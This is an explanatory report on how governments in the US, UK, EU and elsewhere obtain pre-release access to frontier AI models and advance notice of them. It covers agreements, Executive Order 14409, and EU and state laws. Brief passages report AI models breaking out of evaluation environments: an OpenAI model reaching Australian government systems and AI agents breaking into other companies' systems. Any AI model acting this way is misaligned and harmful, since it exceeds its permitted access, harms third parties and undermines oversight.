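# Government access to AI developers' infrastructure and advance notice of new models

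## What governments are offered and how the practice began

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and since 2023 several of them have let government bodies test new systems before public release. Some also tell officials which systems are coming, or give government staff access to parts of their technical infrastructure. Most of this happens under voluntary agreements, though some of it is required by law and some has followed government pressure. Two bodies do much of the testing: a small centre in the US Commerce Department, best known as CAISI, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

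A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a powerful model before, or instead of, its general release. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding security holes in software. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

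Anthropic briefed senior officials across the US government on what its Mythos model could do in attack and defence before any external release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The talks included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. This account and a matching one in The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI* both come from an unnamed company official. Neither article dates the briefings, so it is unclear whether officials had days or months to act on them.

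Anthropic was in a legal fight with the same government at the time. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called this a "narrow contracting dispute", according to Republic World's *Anthropic Talking to the Trump Administration About Its Next AI Model*. He said "the government has to know about this stuff" and promised talks about the next models too. A developer can therefore choose to keep officials informed even while it is in court against them.

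### Why officials want to know early

The main reason for early notice is to give defenders time, because a flaw in a program stays open until someone writes a fix and the people who run the program install it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June. Even if the company's count is generous, attackers with a comparable model could presumably find many of the same flaws. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Early notice is useful to the extent that defenders can patch before that happens.

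Agencies also have to prepare their own networks. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that on 7 and 8 May Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on defending against attacks that use advanced models. Senior officials had been warned before the limited release, but these briefings came a month after it, so many of the people who run the government's computers seem to have been warned only afterwards.

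A government can also reach the private operators of critical systems more easily than a single company can. On the day Anthropic disclosed the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington and urged them to use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, The Straits Times reported. They could hardly have called that meeting without some prior knowledge of the model.

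The government is interested in offence as well as defence. Intelligence agencies collect software flaws to break into foreign networks, and a model that finds flaws can help them. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW to expect "a real equity conversation", because a flaw that the United States exploits in an adversary's network may also exist in American infrastructure that has to be defended. The officials a developer briefs may therefore disagree about whether a given flaw should be fixed.

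### What happens to a model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A developer makes one in a training run, a long computation in which a large cluster of chips adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training material. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, so most customers and testers never receive them. The Glasswing partners, for example, send requests to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

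During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. If the developer continues training after officials have tested a checkpoint, the released model will differ from the one they tested, and someone has to check whether the results still apply.

Before release, the developer also adds safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its use and limiting who may have an account. A tester who runs into a refusal learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do without them. Government testers may therefore want a reduced-safeguard version, with the refusals or filters weakened or removed. Developers also relax safeguards for some private users. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers qualifying security professionals a version with fewer blocking filters, in three tiers of access.

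Developers use many models inside the company before releasing them, and some models are never released. This practice, called internal deployment, matters to officials because a model can do harm at this stage or earlier, while its developer is testing it. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into Australian government websites during an evaluation. An arrangement timed from the planned release date would have come too late for that model.

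### What "access" can mean

In most of the agreements so far, access means that officials or their contractors test the model by giving it questions and tasks and scoring what it does. Testing done before the model's release is called a pre-release evaluation. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the current official page of CAISI, assigns the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Officials can learn a good deal from such tests about what a model can do, but they may learn nothing about how the developer trained it or what it has recently done inside the company.

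For that, officials would need infrastructure access, meaning access to the systems on which the developer trains, tests and runs its models, including test environments, logs and computing clusters. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human prompting), gives an example in an Associated Press story that América TeVé carried in Spanish. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight may conclude that all went well and miss a huge error the agent made on the way, so the tester has to see the full series of steps. Officials can record those steps in tests they run themselves, but they depend on the developer's logs to see what the model did on the developer's own machines.

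Much of the news about "access" concerns a different arrangement, in which government staff do their own work on a developer's service, using computing capacity that the developer provides. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) is about deploying the model within the federal government. The same week, the federal chief information officer sent Cabinet departments an e-mail with the subject line "Mythos Model Access" about protections that would let agencies begin using the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, that waives licence fees and halves the price of usage. Deals of this kind are purchases and don't give officials a view of the next model or a right to inspect the current one.

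The categories partly overlap. The Treasury wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its own software, and an agency that does this also learns what the model can do, though not in a controlled way and probably after the developer has settled the terms of release. When a government is said to "have access" to a model, the first things to find out are which staff have it and for what purpose.

### Notice, incident reports and approval

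Advance notice is information about a model that the developer is planning or training, or has finished but not yet released. It differs from an incident report, which covers something that has already gone wrong, and a developer can be prompt with one and slow with the other.

OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 shows the difference between giving notice of new models and reporting incidents. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that in early June the company said it would comply with President Trump's new voluntary order on pre-release review. On 18 June its model reached non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by e-mail to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian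 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had different duties to the two governments, and its promise to show new models to the United States did not help Australia. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that a new White House task force has since said that developers must report security incidents, a demand separate from any notice of future models.

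Approval means that a developer needs the government's agreement before it can release a model or give it to certain customers. According to public accounts, the April briefing on Mythos involved no such requirement, and Anthropic itself chose to hold the model back. Three months later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Advance notice can become approval without any change in the written terms. Once officials know of a model weeks ahead, they can ask the developer to wait, and a company that sells to the government or fears regulation may find it hard to refuse.

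### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 reviews

The practice began under President Biden, when leading AI companies volunteered to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). In 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and afterwards set up its own institute to test advanced models. Both countries then had staff to examine models, but they depended on companies to provide the models.

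Written agreements followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* reports that the institute would get early access to major new models and work with the companies on research into how to evaluate them and reduce their risks. Anthropic was already sharing some of its models with the British institute.

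In 2025 the new Trump administration put rapid innovation ahead of safety rules, and observers expected the American institute to change direction too. Its work changed less than the rhetoric did. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points out that the institute kept testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The administration returned to pre-release review in the spring of 2026. In May, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow evaluation before and after release. The June 2026 executive order then set up a voluntary review window of up to 30 days.

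Britain's access to new models proved less secure than it had seemed. UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, but the country is home to no major developer, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The Telegraph reported a reversal in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that month that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

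### CAISI's names and its place in government

Documents still use every name the American centre has had. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's 2023 executive order established within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Under Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, dates that change to June 2025.

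On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order appears to have prompted the centre's latest official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which news reports were using by 12 October. The agreements of May 2026 and the evaluations that the centre published before the change still use the name CAISI.

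The centre is still formally part of NIST, which describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It is small for that role, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is also its acting director.

It is less clear who directs the centre in practice. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.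 The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy, is above all of these offices. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence heads the task force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff.

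## Choosing the legal basis: agreement, executive order or statute

A government that wants to examine a model before release can ask the developer to sign an agreement, set up a programme by executive order, or pass a law. The choice matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate. The United States relies on agreements and an executive order, Britain on agreements alone, and the European Union on a statute.

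An agreement commits the parties only to what they signed, and some agreements can't be enforced in court. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where it relies on a power that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. A statute can impose a duty on the developer directly and set a penalty for ignoring it.

### The CAISI agreements

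On 5 May 2026, the centre announced its three newest agreements in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025, but didn't say which clauses had changed.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the tests can run in classified environments. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, which suggests that this is common practice rather than a requirement.

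Most of what a lawyer would look for is missing from the announcement. It doesn't give:

- which models a developer has to offer, or how long before release;
- who picks the checkpoint;
- who owns the findings;
- how long the agreement runs and how either side can end it;
- what follows if a developer declines to hand over a model.

Anyone drafting a similar agreement should settle each of these points in writing. Otherwise, the parties will argue about them in the weeks before a launch, when the developer is in a hurry and the officials have little to bargain with.

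As far as the public record goes, refusal carries no penalty. The 2024 documents were memoranda of understanding, which normally record intentions without creating enforceable duties. A company that stopped sending models would lose some goodwill and the government's test results. Those results matter because a private firm can't easily check on its own whether its model has learned something that only people with security clearances would recognise as dangerous. It is unclear whether a company would accept a month's delay to a profitable product to avoid these losses.

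### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers the review of new models.

Trump gave the job to three officials: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the secretary of homeland security acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through the head of NIST. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, therefore has only a consulting role in a scheme that covers much of what CAISI was already doing.

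The officials first had to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the final determination. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights this choice because the NSA is an intelligence agency, while NIST, the obvious alternative, is a civilian one. The wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes it to mean that he also designates individual models. Cooley also contrasts the classified process with the European Union's public criteria. An American developer can't tell from published rules whether its model is covered, so it has to ask.

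The officials also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offered officials three days would still comply. The period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, although much of the press coverage describes it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected companies on 1 June and to everyone on 1 July, officials could have it from 2 May, about 60 days before the public does. The text doesn't quite fit a developer that skips the trusted partners and releases to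 everyone at once, though the natural reading is that the 30 days are then counted back from the general release.

The last clause of section 3 bars officials from reading the section as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This protects developers only from requirements based on section 3, because section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. A developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule in the order, but the government can still use any other lawful power against it.

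Developers that opt in get no enforceable rights from the order either. It makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but section 5 provides that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, or let a contractor see what it shouldn't, the developer would have to rely on another law or a signed contract. A company joining the framework therefore has good reason to want a written agreement as well.

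### From 90 days to 30

Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he thought an earlier draft "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, that draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. If the account is right, Trump changed the legal character of the review as well as its length.

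A mandatory version would have needed a statute to authorize it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their plans for very large training runs, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president can therefore compel disclosure without a new law if an existing one can be interpreted broadly enough, but the next president can revoke the order.

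Two days after Trump signed the June order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of the companies and the 30-day review, "I think they've all agreed". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports. OpenAI had said publicly that it would comply, but there was not yet a framework to agree to. The same article conflates the review with the order's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a separate body under the treasury secretary that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

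### The unpublished framework of August

The White House met its deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites an official who said the framework was complete by 1 August. But people familiar with the plans told the outlet that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before a briefing on 4 August. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction to design the framework with developers, unless the consultation took a looser form.

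CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported that an official had confirmed the text was final. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether they took part in one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

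The public therefore has only the text of the order, an official's word that the framework exists, and one company's statement that it took part. The threshold, the standards a model has to meet, the conditions of access and the list of participants are not public. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. If it does, it may change little for the companies that had agreements with CAISI.

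The secrecy is a bigger problem for everyone else. A developer that missed the briefing has to decide whether to opt in to terms it hasn't read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House with the same request, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

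Participants take on some risk too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they will get closer security cooperation with defence and civilian agencies, but also more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break it. Holding such details on many models in one place also makes the government's systems a more attractive target.

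### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the European Commission powers that no American agency has under the CAISI agreements or the June order. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, and they apply to companies that provide general-purpose models on the European market. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

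Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, along with any further information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and name the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can demand access through an API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention model weights, so a demand for them would have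 to rest on that general phrase.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses any of this risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and it sent binding requests for information that month.

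These powers are broad but poorly suited to pre-release evaluation. The Act sets no review window and doesn't require providers to submit each new model for government testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission would have a weak legal basis for examining an unfinished model, or one that a company in California uses only in-house. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe altogether. CAISI has no comparable power, but it has tested unreleased models with their safeguards removed because the companies chose to send them.

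### Britain's position

No British statute gives UK AISI a right to examine a model. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to introduce suitable legislation on the most powerful models, but the institute still works by agreement. It has done well under this arrangement. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls it far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart.

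The White House's reported request of September 2026 showed the weakness of relying on agreement. Although the companies had no dispute with Britain, a third party with more influence over them intervened, and Britain had no legal claim to set against the request.

A British statute could have made access a condition of selling in Britain, much as the European law does, and given the companies a legal reason to resist Washington. But a company facing a British duty and a conflicting American request might delay its British launch. For a country without a major developer of its own, the size of its market limits what a law can achieve.

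### American laws on the books and in Congress

Trump's officials say the United States needs no new law. Michael, also vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, told The Information that existing laws are more than sufficient for AI developers. On 4 November he promised that the task force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to them "in the next week or two". He said the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (*US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, The Straits Times). A month later, no such list seems to have appeared.

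STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes guidance that the Justice Department published on 3 December for prosecutors judging the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. The guidance emphasises limits to automated authority, continuous monitoring and independent testing. It creates no duty to show anyone a model, though a developer that has let outsiders test its systems may fare better with prosecutors if something goes wrong later. The guidance comes from the department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the White House body. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the department set up the task force to coordinate its enforcement work and to advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

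Governments can also use existing law as a threat. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) reports Michael's claim that the government can use export controls, which let it require a licence before a company supplies technology abroad, against AI companies that don't cooperate. Michael said that Anthropic became subject to them two hours after it refused to withdraw a model whose protections the government believed someone had broken. Nobody has independently confirmed his account. If it is roughly right, a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme has to consider powers that the scheme's text doesn't mention.

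The official guidance on incidents is voluntary as well. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the steps the three agencies recommend when an AI agent escapes its controls during training or evaluation. The White House task force has said that developers must report security incidents, but it is unclear which law would require this.

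Several bills in Congress would make access compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. They could not deploy an advanced system until they complied, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Tam's *United States*, a survey by a Baker McKenzie lawyer from late November 2026, found several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and pre-deployment evaluations, none of which had become law. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September with a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

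Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. As Tam describes them, these state laws require companies to publish, report and undergo audits, but none requires them to give officials a model before release. California may go further. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers to close what it called a federal "gap".

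### How the arrangements compare

| | Time to set up | What officials can get | If the developer refuses | If the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Probably weeks or months | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | No known penalty | The 2024 agreements survived, on new terms |
| Executive Order 14409 | 60 days for the framework | Covered frontier models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No penalty in the order | The next president can revoke it at once |
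| EU AI Act | Over five years from proposal to fines | Documents, model access and source code, mainly after release | Fines, restriction or recall | Repeal needs a new EU law |
| UK agreements | Probably weeks or months | Models before deployment | No known penalty | Depends on the companies, and on Washington |

In the United States, informal agreements have outlasted an executive order, even though the order carried the president's authority. The new administration revoked Biden's order on its first day, but the agreements that his officials had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic survived and later served as the basis for three more. A predecessor's order is an obvious target for a new government, which has little reason to end an agreement that both sides find useful.

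Stronger legal rights haven't brought deeper access either. The Commission has the strongest formal rights, but CAISI has probably seen more of what developers are about to release. That may change as the Commission gains experience.

### Should access be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point out that companies already give testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards, even though these are dangerous to share. Testers need the developer's engineers to set up such a version and explain its quirks, and engineers who want the test to succeed will do that quickly. If the law forces the company to cooperate, its lawyers are likely to check every answer first, and officials may get only what the statute lists. An agreement is also easier to change when the technology changes.

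Voluntary cooperation fails when it would hurt the company most, for instance when a test might delay a launch or expose an embarrassing incident. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, expects the companies to cut corners on safety, and Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes both.

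Sanger also cites the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, and the developers mostly found out afterwards. These incidents are strong evidence against letting companies monitor themselves, as the White House's September accord asks them to do. They are weaker evidence against voluntary government testing, because a compulsory test shortly before release would have come just as late.

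Stan's complaint that a secret framework favours the large incumbents is also a weaker argument for a statute than it seems, because the White House could publish the framework and keep it voluntary.

The better argument for a statute is that it would cover companies that would never sign an agreement, including reckless newcomers, on the same terms as everyone else. An agreement binds only the developers that are already willing, and they are perhaps the ones officials need to worry about least. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the companies' 2023 pledges under Biden, told Sanger that the White House knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough, and that the federal government will need to act again.

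Sanger compares AI with other industries, writing that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. The aircraft example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the American aviation regulator delegates much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Drug approval depends on trials whose methods took decades to settle, while the tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models are new and change every few months. If a law made release depend on passing them, an unreliable test could block a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

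A law can require developers to give the government access to a model without requiring government approval before release. Opponents of regulation tend to conflate the two, and the clause in section 3 that rules out licences and preclearance makes it easy to overlook that requiring access alone was also possible. Under such a requirement, the developer would hand over the model for a fixed period and could release it when the period ended, unless officials persuaded a court to block the release.

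A law of this kind would protect developers as well. In the United States, companies now volunteer for reviews on unpublished terms, and the officials reviewing them have talked openly about using export controls on firms that don't cooperate. Under a statute, a company would at least know what it was required to do, and a judge could rule that officials had asked for too much.

The hardest objection to answer is that legislation is slow. The European law took more than five years to go from proposal to fines, and a threshold set in a statute can be obsolete by the time it applies. The EU partly addressed this by letting the Commission adjust the 10^25 figure without a new law. Congress could similarly fix the duty to give access, the length of the review window and the penalty for refusal, and leave the choice of tests and technical arrangements to agreements like the ones CAISI already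 has. Congress would still have to decide who sets the threshold and whether developers may read it.

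## Giving notice: when, to whom and what to say

Officials can't reserve staff, computers or a classified room for a model they haven't heard of. A rule on notice has to specify which event triggers the duty to notify, how soon the developer must do so, whom it must tell and what information it must give. The rule also has to cover changes of plan, because training and release dates shift.

Of the laws on the books at the end of 2026 that people describe as notice rules, only the European Union's requires a developer to tell an authority about a model that doesn't exist yet. China requires a filing before a service opens to the public, when the model is already finished. California requires developers to publish a report at release, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United States once required developers to report planned training runs, under an order that lasted 15 months.

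### Notice before training

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if it exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to July 2026, allows the developer two weeks to give notice, starting when the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

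A developer usually knows early whether a model will cross the threshold, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell companies to estimate the total computing power before the large training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notice period begins then. If it is below, the company has to keep monitoring its use of computing power and notify the Commission once it can see that the model will cross the threshold.

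The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A developer could argue that it doesn't "know" a model will cross the threshold until training is well under way, since some runs fail and companies cut others short. That argument seems weak if the company has booked enough chips to exceed the threshold many times over, but fair if it plans to stop just below it.

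The bigger gap is that a company may owe no notice for a model it plans to use only in-house, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers still disagree about how far the Act covers internal deployment. According to the recital behind the rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate models coming to market, which fits the narrower reading.

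If a company fails to give notice, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine, but it would first have to find out that the model exists. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mostly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers where talks fail.

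The American rule was broader in one respect, because it did not depend on a model being placed on the market. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, applied to "ongoing or planned" work on models that would take more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report who held the model weights, and anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

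In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a quarterly report covering plans for the following six months. It hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order, and no federal requirement has replaced it. Under Trump's own order of June 2026, asking for an assessment is optional. The companies that signed the White House accord in September have since agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but none of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) involves telling the government about a coming model.

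### Notice at release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys such a model or a substantially modified version of one, so a report posted on launch day is enough. The report is meant for the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's law, under which similar information goes directly to regulators.

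The report required by SB 53 must cover the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). A company complies if it already puts this information in a system card, the document on tests and risks that often accompanies a new model. SB 53 therefore made an existing practice mandatory for the largest developers but did not require them to disclose the information any earlier.

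Under SB 53, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, but giving it to companies for their own use appears to. A developer that stages a release, giving a model to trusted partners for their own use in April and to everyone in July, should probably publish in April.

The closest thing to advance notice in California is a separate duty for large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and the developer proposes the other schedule. An official who reads the summaries closely might work out that a new model is in use, but a company can meet the duty without giving a model's name or planned release date.

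New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with SB 53. The two laws now require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

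New York kept a requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. The department learns nothing from it about what the developers are building. The department also has broad power to make rules under the Act and might try to ask for more, but a demand for notice of particular models would probably end up in court.

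In Europe the fuller document is also due by the time the model goes on the market. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the risks the company looked for, what it did about them and why it decided to go ahead. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version straight away. So the AI Office may hear of a model half a year before release, but the code doesn't entitle it to the detailed risk analysis until the model is released.

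China's rule is closer to approval than to notice. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators treat a completed filing as a condition of public launch. The filing focuses heavily on content, including the sources of training data, lists of blocked keywords and banks of test questions. The requirement doesn't depend on computing power, so a modest public chatbot needs a filing while a far more capable model used only for research doesn't.

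### One training run under each rule

The rules are easier to compare when applied to a single model. Suppose a developer plans one with 1 trillion active parameters (the learned numbers the model uses for each piece of text) and wants to train it on 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The European Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for large language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

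Each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. The run therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

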